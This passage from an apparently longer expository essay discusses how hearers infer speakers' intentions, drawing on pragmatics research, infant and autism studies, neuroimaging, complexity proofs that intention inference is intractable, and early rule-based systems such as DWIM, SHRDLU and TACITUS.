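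On this account, the word "reports" slightly activates everything the assistant associates with reports. If the assistant was talking about the tax inquiry at lunch, the legal department's email is already partly active and soon comes to mind. Otherwise the assistant may not think of it at all, which seems realistic. But the account works only if brain activity tracks relevance, and Sperber thinks it does mainly because natural selection would have favoured brains in which it did. He calls his view vague and speculative, and says it needs more evidence and a formal model. Like Pinker's constraint network, it also does not explain how the right connections form.

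### Speed, illusions and the wrong Neil

People understand speakers quickly, and certain sentences fool them despite what they know. Both observations still suggest that understanding speakers might be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense, but Allott (2023), in *Encapsulation, inference and utterance interpretation*, finds neither conclusive.

The argument from speed is that processes with open access to a person's beliefs are slow and reflective, but hearers normally interpret utterances quickly and automatically. However, wide access doesn't require a long search if the most active beliefs automatically come to mind, as they do on Sperber's account. *Hearing Meanings* (Gasparri and Murez 2019) discusses another explanation, from the philosopher Berit Brogaard. She proposes that listeners typically perceive what an utterance means rather than infer it, and that context works by altering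 the perception. That would account for the speed, but the legal department's email would still have to affect the perception somehow.

The best-known linguistic illusion is the Moses illusion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Their knowledge about Noah does not seem to affect how they understand the question, just as measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion does not stop the lines from looking unequal.

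The comparison fails once somebody points out the mistake. The lines still look unequal, but a person who remembers Noah immediately notices what is wrong with the question. Allott doesn't think this refutes encapsulation, because the ordinary process of interpretation could still be encapsulated while a separate capacity corrects its results. So the illusion is compatible with both views. It shows that hearers don't check a question against everything they know about its subject, but any process that stops early, encapsulated or not, would have the same effect. An assistant who knows that the audit is on Friday might well say "Of course" to a request about "Thursday's audit" and only later wonder which day the manager meant.

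Other illusions don't settle the matter. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. Allott notes that some illusions don't depend on reaching any stable interpretation, so they can't show that an interpretation resists correction. In the inversion illusion, people understand a sentence as the reverse of its literal meaning. The standard example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Most people take this as advice to treat every head injury seriously, but it literally recommends ignoring them all. Allott attributes the illusion partly to hearers' background knowledge that head injuries can be dangerous. This knowledge apparently overrides the grammar, which is the opposite of what one would expect from encapsulation.

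Allott's positive argument is that interpretation requires information that is not in the input and is neither purely linguistic nor purely stereotypical. The point about stereotypes matters because an encapsulated module could store its own, such as that auditors inspect documents and that offices shred old paper. It is much less likely to contain one particular email from the legal department.

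Mazzarella takes a good example from Carston. A lecturer has a young son called Neil and a colleague with the same name. One of her students tells her, "Neil has broken his leg." The lecturer, an anxious mother, thinks first of her son. But the student doesn't know she has a son called Neil, and does know the colleague, who teaches her syntax. The lecturer therefore concludes that the student means her colleague. To work out which Neil the sentence is about, she needs to consider what this student knows about her son, which is neither a fact about English nor part of any stereotype. This fits Allott's further claim that such knowledge affects what a speaker asserts as well as what she implies.

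### Infants, autism and the brain

If people have a special procedure for communication, it should respond to communicative acts and not to similar movements that communicate nothing. Vaccargiu reviews experiments on infants with this prediction in mind. In one, by Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (2005), an experimenter hid a toy in one of two buckets without letting the child, aged 14 or 18 months, see which. In one condition, she pointed at the correct bucket while making eye contact, raising her eyebrows and looking back and forth between the child and the bucket. In the other, she extended her finger in much the same way but pretended to be examining her wrist. The children chose the correct bucket more often than chance in the first condition and searched at random in the second.

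Cornelia Schulze and Tomasello (2015) tested a longer inference. Eighteen-month-olds played with a machine that made funny sounds when they put cubes into it, and learned to open a locked box of spare cubes with a special key. When the cubes ran out, an experimenter held up the key, looked from it to the child, and put it down in front of her. Half the children took the key, opened the box and fetched more cubes. In two other conditions the key was just as easy to see, but the experimenter either dropped it and examined it with a puzzled look, or pushed it towards the child by accident. Only 3 of 40 children in these conditions used the key to open the box.

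Half is far from all, but the difference between the conditions is large. Vaccargiu concludes that a single procedure, specialised for communication and guided by expectations of relevance, is the most economical explanation. The results also fit other explanations. A child with a general ability to read intentions, who pays more attention to people who look her in the eye, might behave the same way. The experiment with the key is also hard to reconcile with strict encapsulation. What the experimenter meant by showing the key depended on a fact about one particular box, which the children had learned shortly before, and it is hard to see why a comprehension module would already have that fact in its own store.

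Many autistic people have difficulty with both mind-reading and understanding speakers. Sperber and Wilson cite a correlation between understanding irony and the ability to reason about what one person thinks another person thinks. This evidence supports the idea that comprehension involves mind-reading. But it doesn't help decide whether mind-reading includes a special comprehension module, because the two abilities would also tend to fail together if people applied a general mind-reading ability to speech.

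More recent work makes the clinical evidence harder to interpret. *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind* (2017), a paper on autistic children, argues that only some inferences about speakers require mind-reading. At the simplest level, a hearer accepts whatever interpretation is relevant to himself. Such an assistant might shred the reports because that is how they normally clear things out. An assistant at the next level would also consider what the manager knows, such as whether she has read the legal department's email. Tests that mix these levels may measure different abilities in different children. *Opening New Worlds of Meaning* (2025), a review of research on figurative language in autism, reports that about 84 per cent of one large clinical sample had some form of language impairment. One child may therefore miss a metaphor because of limited vocabulary, while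 another with good grammar and vocabulary may have trouble working out the speaker's intention.

Autistic traits do not always make a difference either. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) used a game in which players work out what a symbol refers to, and an early pilot found no evidence that scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits mattered. People without any diagnosis also vary. *Pragmatics Always Matters* (2020) lists occupation, culture, language experience and working memory among the influences on how people understand figurative language. This variety is hard to reconcile with one standard module that either works normally or is damaged, though a module that develops through learning could differ from person to person.

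Brain imaging can help test whether language and mind-reading use the same parts of the brain. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov and colleagues (2022) used functional MRI to record brain activity in 43 people, locating the language network and the mind-reading network separately in each person. They then measured how closely activity in each network followed stories and dialogues about people's mental states, silent films and animations that conveyed mental states without words, and an expository text with little mental state content. Activity in the mind-reading network followed material about mental states with or without language, but followed the expository text only weakly. Activity in the language network followed spoken material more closely than silent material.

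Understanding what a speaker means seems to involve both the language network and the network for thinking about minds. In *Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues* (2026), non-literal speech produced more activity than literal speech in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a classic language area, and in the medial prefrontal cortex and around the temporo-parietal junction, which researchers associate with thinking about minds. Some of this difference may reflect extra effort, if the non-literal remarks were harder to understand. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* (2025), a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, found several regions active both when people understand sentences or stories and when they reason about minds without words. But the two networks have a similar layout, so averaging over many people may exaggerate the overlap.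 Paunov's team reduced that problem by locating the networks in each person.

None of these studies isolates a region that deals only with speakers' meanings. This matters more to Sperber, who expects modules to be neurologically distinct even if each is spread over several places, than to Vaccargiu, who doesn't think the comprehension procedure needs brain tissue of its own. Even finding such a region wouldn't show that it was encapsulated, since separate regions can exchange a lot of information.

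### From people to machines

A machine doesn't have to work out intentions the way people do. It might reach the same interpretations through written rules or fitted parameters that resemble nothing in the brain. Child development is also a poor guide to the order in which a machine could acquire these abilities, because infants can interpret pointing before they have much language, while a language model learns mainly from text.

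The human procedure also depends on a similarity between speaker and hearer that a machine may lack. Stopping at the first satisfactory interpretation is reasonable only if the speaker can predict what will come to the hearer's mind first. Sperber and Wilson describe Peter and Mary walking in a London park when Peter sees John, an acquaintance who moved to Australia three months ago. Peter knows at once that Mary will notice John, remember Australia and wonder why he is back, because similar considerations guide their attention. The manager makes the same sort of prediction when she decides that "clear out" will do. If her assistant is a program, the interpretation it reaches first may depend on the order of its rules or on its training data, and she may have no idea which one that is. A program that followed the two steps perfectly could therefore misunderstand her where a human colleague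 wouldn't. To avoid this, it would need to reach interpretations in roughly the order a colleague would, or have some way of working out which one she expected it to reach first.

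## How hard it is to compute an intention

The mathematical counterpart of Fodor's worry about relevance is how quickly the work of finding the best explanation grows as the number of facts that might matter increases. Suppose the assistant doesn't know the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about the office, such as whether the tax inquiry is still open or whether the scans are complete. If no answer settles any other, there are 2³⁰ combinations of answers, or about a billion. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would take 18 minutes to check them all for 30 questions, and more than 36,000 years for 60.

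Many unknowns don't always require this much work. If each answer multiplied the odds of deletion by a fixed amount, the assistant would need only 30 multiplications. The difficulty comes from facts that matter only in combination. For example, the legal department's email matters only while the tax inquiry is open. The mathematical question is whether some method can always avoid going through the combinations.

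### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². If no method does, the problem is intractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare n² with exponential growth, 2ⁿ. At the computing speed they assume, an input of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds with n² steps and more than 350 years with 2ⁿ. Faster hardware hardly helps with exponential growth, since a computer a thousand times as fast could only increase the input size by about ten in the same time.

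The usual evidence that a problem is intractable is a proof that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none exists, but this is unproven. Calling a problem intractable therefore assumes that this belief, or a similar one, is true.

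An NP-hard problem can also have easy cases. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give the example of a travelling salesperson who must visit every city once and return home without exceeding a certain distance. The general problem is NP-hard, but if the cities lie on a circle, the salesperson can go round it.

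### From explanations to goals

Much of the work on the difficulty of abduction uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows to each variable from the variables that directly affect it, plus a small table of probabilities for each variable. Storing a probability for every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables would take about a billion entries, but if each variable depends directly on at most two others, the network needs no more than 120.

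A compact store of knowledge doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that finding the most probable setting of all the variables given the evidence is NP-hard, even when the size of the network grows only in proportion to the number of variables. In the audit example, this setting would be the most probable combination of everything the assistant doesn't know, including what the manager wants and whether the inquiry is open.

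The assistant only needs to know what she wants, but working that out is even harder than finding the most probable complete story. To compare deletion with archiving, the assistant has to add up the probabilities of all the stories in which she wants deletion, then do the same for archiving. Park and Darwiche showed in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2004) that problems of this kind are among the hardest in NP^PP, a class that most computer scientists believe goes well beyond NP. They remain hard even on some simple networks where finding the most probable complete story is easy.

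Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, proved a similar result about inferring goals from actions. They studied Bayesian inverse planning, a model developed by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. In this model, an observer assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals well, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals from the actions. People can have several goals at once. If a man pauses to scratch his chin while tying his shoelaces, the best explanation is that he wants both to tie his laces and to relieve an itch. An observer who considers 30 goals, each of which the man may or may not have, again faces about a billion combinations. Without limits on the input, inferring the man's combination of goals is NP-hard.

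### What makes a speaker easy to understand

Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues argued in *Intentional communication* (2011) that the difficulty of understanding communicative actions depends on the situation, and they extended the inverse-planning model to find out how. Some neuroscientists had argued that understanding these actions is easy because the brain extracts intentions directly from what it sees. Stephen Levinson had argued that it is intractable in principle because a speaker might have any of an indefinite number of intentions.

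Their sender has two sorts of goal. Communicative goals are things she wants the receiver to recognise, and instrumental goals are her other aims. A driver who signals to another at night that his lights are off, for instance, is also trying to drive safely and stay on her route. The receiver sees what she does but doesn't know her other aims, and has to find the most probable combination of communicative goals. If g is one such combination and h is a combination of other aims, the receiver wants the g with the largest value of

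P(g | what she did) = Σₕ P(g, h | what she did)

The sum has one term for every possible h, so if the sender may or may not have each of k other aims, there are 2ᵏ terms. The sender, for her part, must find a sequence of actions that serves her other aims and leads the receiver to infer the right communicative goals. Van Rooij's team proved that both problems are NP-hard.

They then looked for limits that would make the problems fixed-parameter tractable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it may grow very fast with certain chosen quantities, called parameters, but grows only polynomially with everything else. Suppose a method takes 2ᵏ × n² steps, where k is the number of candidate goals and n is the size of the rest of the network. With five candidate goals, 2ᵏ is only 32, and doubling the rest of what the receiver knows quadruples the work. With 40 candidates,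 2ᵏ is about a trillion, and the method is too slow to use however little else the receiver knows.

The table gives the main results of van Rooij and colleagues. "Messages" are the communicative goals, and ambiguity is low when the most probable interpretation has a probability close to 1.

| What stays small | Receiver's problem | Sender's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | Intractable | Intractable |
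| Ambiguity | Intractable | Intractable |
| Other aims and messages | Tractable | Intractable |
| Other aims and ambiguity | Tractable | Intractable |
| Other aims, messages and length of the action sequence | Tractable | Tractable |
| Other aims, ambiguity and length of the action sequence | Tractable | Unknown in 2011 |

A clear signal isn't enough by itself, because to work out that one interpretation is far more probable than the rest, the receiver has to consider everything else the sender might be trying to do. The manager may also want to save on storage, impress the auditors, free the meeting room or hide a mistake, and each of these aims changes how likely she is to say "clear out" and mean "delete". If the receiver can assume she has few such aims, either a clear signal or a small number of messages is enough.

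The sender's task is harder because she has to search through possible actions and predict how the receiver would interpret each one. If there are only a few possible actions, she can run the receiver's method on every sequence. The manager's brief instruction may therefore have saved her some of this searching as well as the effort of talking.

These models leave out much of what worried Fodor. They assume that both parties already know which facts are relevant and how those facts are connected, and van Rooij's team admit that this sweeps a good deal of complexity "under the rug". Even with the frame problem in effect already solved, the calculation is intractable. The tractable cases are limited too, because they require the receiver to have seen every relevant action and event. An assistant who missed Tuesday's meeting would have to consider what might have happened there.

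### Beliefs about beliefs, and the meanings of words

The assistant may also need to consider what the manager knows, and perhaps what she thinks the assistant knows. Van de Pol and colleagues modelled this with dynamic epistemic logic, which represents the situations each person considers possible and updates them as events happen. They proved the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE consists of the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP.

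Working out an intention can involve nested beliefs, as in "she thinks that I think that she knows". Van de Pol's team proved that limiting the depth of nesting doesn't by itself make computing an intention tractable. Several experiments have found that people's performance drops sharply at about the fourth level, but this may be for some other reason, such as the strain on memory.

Listeners also have to learn how a particular speaker uses words. *Intractability of Bayesian belief-updating during communication* (van de Braak, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a friend who asks for the "dragonfruit" and, when asked whether that is the orange one, says, "no, the pink one". The listener now knows which fruit to pass, but has also learned something about the word. Perhaps all dragonfruits are pink, or perhaps it is the shape that matters. The number of possible updates grows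 exponentially with the number of features, and the paper proves that several variants of leading models of this process are intractable.

In a student thesis, *Improving the Tractable Lexicon Size for the Rational Speech Act Model*, Hilbrands (2021) had already suggested that the search through possible vocabularies was probably what made one such model intractable. With only five words and six objects, a vocabulary needs 30 yes-or-no entries to state which words apply to which objects, so there are about a billion possible vocabularies. The assistant faces a similar problem after learning that "clear out" meant "archive" this time. The manager might always use it that way, or only before audits, or only about paper.

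### Whether approximation helps

The assistant doesn't need a perfect calculation, but settling for an approximate one doesn't make the problem tractable in general. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue this in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, against the natural objection to all these proofs that people approximate. Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi had proved in 1998 that even finding an explanation with close to the highest probability is NP-hard. Finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold between 0 and 1 is also NP-hard, however low the threshold. Kwisthout's team accept that quick, rough methods often work well in practice, but only on some kinds of input, and they want modellers to say which.

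Kwisthout and van Rooij point out in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference* that "approximate" is also ambiguous. An approximate explanation can be almost as probable as the best one, similar to it in content, or likely to be the best one. An explanation that is close in one of these senses may be far off in another. If archiving has a probability of 51 per cent and deletion 49 per cent, deletion is almost as probable, but it destroys the reports. An interpretation could also be right about which reports the manager meant, the deadline and the reason, and wrong only about whether to shred them.

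One promising method aims for an answer that is likely to be the best. It fills in the unknown background facts at random, finds the best explanation for that setting, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If archiving comes out best in 95 per cent of settings, a vote of three is right more than 99 times in a hundred. If archiving wins in only 51 per cent, the vote needs thousands of samples, and as the margin shrinks further the number can become exponential. Kwisthout and van Rooij show that the method is fast if the background rarely changes the answer, each variable has few possible values, and the connections in the network are mostly local. It therefore suits situations where few background facts usually matter, even though any of them might. However, the majority vote overrides the unusual circumstances in which the manager wanted something else.

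In a recent preprint, *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers someone who knows how a signal is produced but must work out how to respond to it. In the audit, suppose archiving is worth 10 to the manager if she wanted it and 8 if she wanted deletion, while deletion is worth 10 if she wanted it and 1 if she didn't. An assistant who ignores her words and always archives gets at least 80 per cent of the best possible result. Liu proved that if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even slightly more than 80 per cent after every possible signal, for every way of producing signals, even when there are only two possible signals. A good average is easier to achieve, because sampling comes close to the best average result when the number of possible signals is limited.

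Liu's hard cases contain a logic puzzle built into the process that produces the signal, which is not how managers choose their words. Most proofs of this kind also concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every case, but don't show how often ordinary instructions are hard.

### What the proofs apply to

The proofs apply to any system that tries to solve the problem. Van Rooij's team say that no algorithm in any neural mechanism could solve their unrestricted problems quickly, and the same is true of an expert system or a language model. So intractability is a poor reason to prefer learned systems to rule-based ones. Nor does the NP-hardness of the general problem show that machines can't understand instructions, since people face the same problem and usually succeed. Any system that succeeds quickly must exploit some structure in the situations it meets, make errors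 in some of them, or both.

Training lets a system do much of the work in advance. White, Mu and Goodman, in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, explored this idea for speakers, who might learn from experience to choose informative words without reasoning about the listener afresh each time. A trained network can be quick because it has already learned regularities that a program without them would have to search for. But most computer scientists doubt that a network of manageable size could correctly solve every large instance of an NP-hard problem, however long it trained. It has to rely on new cases resembling its training cases in the relevant ways.

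Society may provide some of the structure. Zeppi and Blokpoel examine the idea that teaching, imitation and social norms make people easier to interpret by making them more alike. They conclude that only certain kinds of likeness help. Sharing the same intentions may not be enough, because the shared set may still be enormous. It helps more if people pursue few goals at a time, with few possibilities for each, or if their actions clearly indicate their goals. Fixed procedures in an office create some of these conditions among its staff.

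Encapsulation is another way to make the problem tractable. A filing program that considers only five yes-or-no facts can check all 32 combinations instantly, but it will delete the reports if the sixth fact is the legal department's email. The results on receivers show that speed doesn't always require a small store of information. The method used there can handle a large network as long as the sender has few possible goals. Carruthers's limited search might do this too, though he doesn't prove that it would be fast.

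The assistant can also reduce the computation by asking what the manager meant. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated agents that reasoned about each other with agents that could signal when they hadn't understood. A simple way of asking for clarification reduced the computation but made conversations longer, and the benefit depended heavily on how the mechanism worked. The manager can answer "Delete or archive?" in a few seconds, but the assistant must first realise that there is something to ask.

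## Rule-based programs built to work out what people meant

In the late 1960s the American computer scientist Warren Teitelman began adding a feature he named DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", to a Lisp programming system. When a program stopped at a name the system didn't recognise, DWIM looked for a known name with similar spelling, substituted it and continued running the program. It asked the user first in its "cautious" setting, but usually didn't in its "trusting" setting. This worked because a program contains a limited number of names, and a mistyped name usually looks like the right one.

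According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, Teitelman also added DWIM to a command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The text editor there put a dollar sign at the end of the names of backup files, so one user typed "delete *$" to delete them. He had no backup files, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete *" and started deleting everything on the disk. He lost about half a dozen files before he could stop it. The story may be exaggerated, but the mistake is easy to understand because "delete *" closely resembles what he typed. Only someone who knew what the dollar sign was for would see that he couldn't have meant to delete everything.

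SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, took typed instructions about a simulated table holding blocks, pyramids and a box. If a user typed "Grasp the pyramid" when there were several, SHRDLU replied that it didn't understand which pyramid the user meant. If a user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, the program took "it" to mean the taller block and reported that assumption.

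SHRDLU could do this because it had a complete record of its small world and could check every pyramid in it. Winograd knew how much understanding language depends on such knowledge. In one of his examples, a city council refuses some demonstrators a permit. If the reason given is that "they" feared violence, "they" are the councillors, but if it is that "they" advocated revolution, "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know something about councils and revolutions to tell who is meant.

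### A clerk at a train station

James Allen and Raymond Perrault's *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980) describes a program that played a clerk at a station's information desk and used rules to work out why a traveller was asking something. Suppose she asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" By convention, this is a question about what the clerk knows, and "Yes" would answer it. The program reasons roughly as follows.

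1. She has asked whether the clerk knows the departure time, so she wants to know whether he knows it.
2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true. So she may want the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk has to know the time before he can tell her. So she may want him to tell her.
4. If he tells her, she will know the time. So she may want to know the time.
5. A traveller needs to know when a train leaves in order to catch it. So she may want to board the Windsor train.

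The program allows a traveller only two goals, boarding a train or meeting one, so it can stop working out her goal once it reaches either. It then searches her plan for obstacles, which are things she can't easily do without help. She doesn't know the train time and probably doesn't know the gate, so a helpful clerk tells her both.

None of the five steps is certain, since she might be an inspector checking whether the staff know the timetable. The program therefore kept several partial explanations and scored them. It lowered an explanation's score if, for example, the traveller would be trying to achieve something that was already true. Allen and Perrault also distinguished what she meant from what the clerk could only guess. If she intended him to follow her reasoning as far as step 4, she was asking for the time but not the gate, even though knowing the gate would be useful to her.

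The program depends heavily on having only two goals to consider. Without that limit, it could keep inferring further goals, from boarding the train to visiting Windsor, and from there to seeing a sister or attending a funeral. A short list also keeps the calculation manageable, as van Rooij's results on receivers would suggest, but the manager's assistant has no such list.

### Interpretation as the cheapest proof

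In 1985, a group including Jerry Hobbs at SRI International, a research institute in California, began developing a more general method. Their program was called TACITUS (The Abductive Commonsense Inference Text Understanding System). In *Interpretation as Abduction* (1988), Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues proposed that interpreting a sentence means finding the best explanation of why it would be true.

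TACITUS interprets a sentence by turning it into a logical formula and trying to derive that formula from its knowledge base. It usually can't derive the whole formula, because people rarely tell others only what they already know. The program can assume the parts it can't prove, but each assumption adds a penalty, and the proof with the lowest total penalty becomes the interpretation. The parts it proves link the sentence to knowledge that the speaker and hearer share, while the parts it assumes are new information.

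The group's early texts were reports about broken machinery, such as "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm." A reader has to work out which compressor and which alarm the writer meant, how lubricating oil relates to the alarm, and whether "after" goes with the disengaging or with the compressor. The reader also has to see that "after the alarm" means after the alarm sounded. TACITUS puts all of these problems into one formula, so proving it solves them together.

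The price of an assumption depends on how the sentence presents the information. In 1988 the group suggested these prices, in imaginary dollars, to show the rough proportions.

| Part of the formula | Price of assuming it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite phrase ("a compressor") | $1 | It usually introduces something new |
| Statement made by a verb ("disengaged") | $3 | It is usually news |
| Noun without an article ("compressor") | $5 | It could be new or already known |
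| Definite phrase ("the compressor") | $10 | The hearer should already know which one |
| Requirement that a word imposes ("after" needs an event) | $10 | People rarely use these to convey news |
| Unstated link ("lube-oil" and "alarm") | $20 | Assuming the link leaves the problem unsolved |

Rules pass these prices along. Each condition of a rule has a weight, which determines what fraction of the price the program pays to assume that condition. Take a rule with two conditions:

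P₁ (weight 0.6) and P₂ (weight 0.6) → Q

Suppose assuming Q carries a penalty of 10. The program can instead explain Q by assuming P₁ and P₂, which carry a penalty of 6 each, or 12 in total. Assuming Q without speculating about what lies behind it therefore has the lower penalty. But if the program already knows P₁, part of the evidence for the more specific explanation is in place. The program then only has to assume P₂, so that explanation's penalty falls to 6, below the 10 for assuming Q.

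In one of the group's examples, something that is a car (weight 0.8) and has no top (weight 0.4) is a convertible. If assuming that something is a convertible costs 10, the cost drops to 4 when the program already knows it is a car, but only to 8 when the program knows only that it has no top. To test whether the weights feel right, Hobbs and colleagues ask readers to imagine two doors, with a car behind one and something with no top behind the other. Anyone hoping to win a convertible would open the first door.

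The program can also lower the total cost by treating two things as one. Suppose P₁ and P₂ imply Q₁, while P₂ and P₃ imply Q₂, with every weight again 0.6. Assuming Q₁ and Q₂ at 10 each costs 20. Assuming P₁, P₂ and P₃ costs only 18, because the program counts P₂ once. This is useful because texts repeat themselves. In "Inspection of oil filter revealed metal particles," inspecting something causes a person to learn about it, and so does revealing it. If both words refer to the same instance of learning, the inspector is the one who learned about the particles, which the sentence doesn't state. It also doesn't state that the particles were in the filter, but they presumably were, because a filter is there to catch particles.

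"The Boston office called," an example from the longer version of the paper that Hobbs and others published in 1993, shows the whole method at work. An office can't make a telephone call, so somebody connected with the office must have called. The sentence doesn't state what Boston has to do with the office either. In words, the formula to prove is:

A person called who has some link to an office, and that office has some link to Boston.

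Suppose the program knows that O is an office in Boston and that John is a person who works for O. It also has rules saying that a person is linked to the office they work for and that an office is linked to the city it is in. It can now prove that there is an office linked to Boston and a person, John, linked to that office. It can't prove the call, so it assumes it, with a penalty of 3. The program therefore concludes that John from the Boston office called, and it treats the call as the new information.

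If the program had no stored facts and had to assume everything, the 1988 penalties would total 73: 3 for the call, 20 for each of the two links, and 10 each for the person, the office and Boston, counting the name as a definite phrase. If its stored facts included the office but nobody who worked there, the total would be 33, because it would have to assume the call, a person and that person's link with the office. Preferring known things can also lead to errors. If the office has forty employees and the stored facts include only John, the program will infer that John called.

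The results depend on the weights. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that each weight should ideally reflect how often something that meets the condition is also what the rule concludes. In practice, they set the weights by "a rough, intuitive sense of semantic contribution" and adjusted them on sample texts. They were still looking for a satisfactory account of what the weights meant.

### From sentences to plans

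TACITUS looks for what would make a sentence true. An instruction isn't true or false, so the assistant has to explain why the manager gave it. A footnote in the 1988 paper discusses "It's cold in here," said by someone who wants the window closed, and suggests looking for the most economical interpretation that is coherent with the speaker's interests. That seems right, but a program needs rules about people's interests to do this, rather than rules about compressors.

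Appelt and Pollack (1992), in *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, extended the method to behaviour. They used weights to compare competing explanations of what someone was doing, and argued that the approach suits reasoning about mental states. They also showed how to use it to restate an earlier model, by Kurt Konolige and Pollack, of how an observer attributes a plan to a person. The program explains an action by making assumptions about the beliefs and aims behind it. Giving an instruction is also an action, so the method can in principle be applied to the manager who said "clear out the old reports". The program would look for the plan that, according to the weights, best explains why she said it.

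### How TACITUS did in 1991

In 1991, TACITUS took part in the third Message Understanding Conference (MUC-3), a public evaluation. Fifteen teams wrote programs to read news articles about terrorism in Latin America and fill in a database entry for each relevant attack. An entry recorded who had done what to whom, when, where and with what result. The teams had 1,300 articles to work with before the organisers tested the programs on 100 new ones.

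In one of the practice articles, a cargo train derailed after hitting a dynamite charge, and an inspector died in the explosion. The article doesn't use the word "bomb". TACITUS had rules stating that dynamite is an explosive, that an object made of an explosive is a bomb, that hitting a bomb results in an explosion, that explosions cause damage, and that derailing is a kind of damage. From these it inferred that a bombing had derailed the train. It also treated the explosion that killed the inspector as the same one, because this required assuming less than a second explosion would.

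Nobody had marked the fact about dynamite as relevant to trains. TACITUS could use any rule in any proof, so within its own store of knowledge it had something like the openness Fodor attributed to thinking. But that store was small, with about 1,100 places and about 550 rules. Roughly 60 of the rules described attacks, 430 connected particular words to those descriptions, and 60 dealt with compound nouns, possessives and phrases with "of".

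*The TACITUS System* (Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, 1991) reports that TACITUS found 25 per cent of the possible correct answers in the evaluation (its recall) and that 48 per cent of the answers it gave were right (its precision). Its precision was the highest of any team's, and its recall was around the middle. A later paper by members of the same group puts recall at 24 per cent and precision at 40 per cent, and doesn't explain the difference. The scoring was also erratic. One mishandled semicolon could lower recall by four points, and the group advised readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt".

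Their error analysis is more informative. They traced 269 mistakes in the first 20 test articles to their causes, and the table lists the main causes.

| Cause | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| A simple rule was missing, such as that "bishop" is a profession | 49 |
| The program didn't know a word | 38 |
| The search for a proof ran out of time | 28 |
| The program misread the grammar | 26 |
| The program treated two different things as one | 25 |
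| The dictionary contained an error | 24 |
| The grammar and interpretation components used different conventions | 22 |
| A complex rule or theory was missing | 14 |
| A filter discarded a relevant sentence | 11 |
| A rule was too loose, so that "damage to the economy" could count as terrorism | 8 |

Missing or faulty knowledge about words and the world accounts for 133 of these mistakes, or about half. Some of the missing knowledge was trivial, like the rule about bishops, but some was not, such as the theory needed to infer who was responsible for a bombing from a terrorist group's flag at the site. The report describes that theory only as "whatever it is that one must know" to draw the conclusion.

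Gaps in the program's knowledge also caused wrong answers, not just missing ones. The program favored interpretations that treated two things as one, so it needed rules to tell things apart. Without such rules, it could merge almost any two things without contradiction. A similar program in the manager's office might mistake an email about another department's reports for one about hers.

TACITUS found 37 per cent of the answers in 100 articles its developers had studied, against 25 per cent in the new ones. The group had entered an earlier evaluation in 1989, based on naval messages, but only about 20 of the core rules from that work were useful for terrorism. They expected little more to carry over from the terrorism rules to the next subject. The group spent about 800 hours on the system between February and May 1991, including 220 on interpretation and on producing the database entries,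 and named time as the limiting factor in their report.

### Keeping the search short

The other difficulty was the size of the search. At each step of a proof, TACITUS could try to prove a statement, assume it, or identify it with something it had already assumed, so the number of possible proofs grew exponentially with the number of steps. The search ran out of time less often than the group had feared, as the 28 mistakes in the table suggest, but only because they had shortened it in several ways.

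TACITUS skipped sentences that looked irrelevant. Its developers built a statistical filter for this by counting which words and short sequences of words appeared in relevant sentences. In the first 20 test articles, the filter let through 75 of 370 sentences, including 42 of the 51 relevant ones. A keyword check, added to catch relevant sentences the filter had missed, recovered 5 of the other 9 but also let through 57 irrelevant sentences. TACITUS therefore wasn't purely rule-based, and its developers judged the statistical filter "extremely successful".

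They also limited which parts of the system could use which information. Ideally the program would have considered grammar and meaning together, since a sentence's likely meaning can help show how its words fit together. That would have taken an enormous amount of work, so a separate parser chose a grammatical analysis first and passed it on. The check for contradictions used only a few simple tests, such as whether a person belonged to two groups that can't overlap. The program compared times and places only at the last stage, when it was too late to look for another interpretation. In effect, the group made parts of the system more encapsulated to save time, which led to some of the errors.

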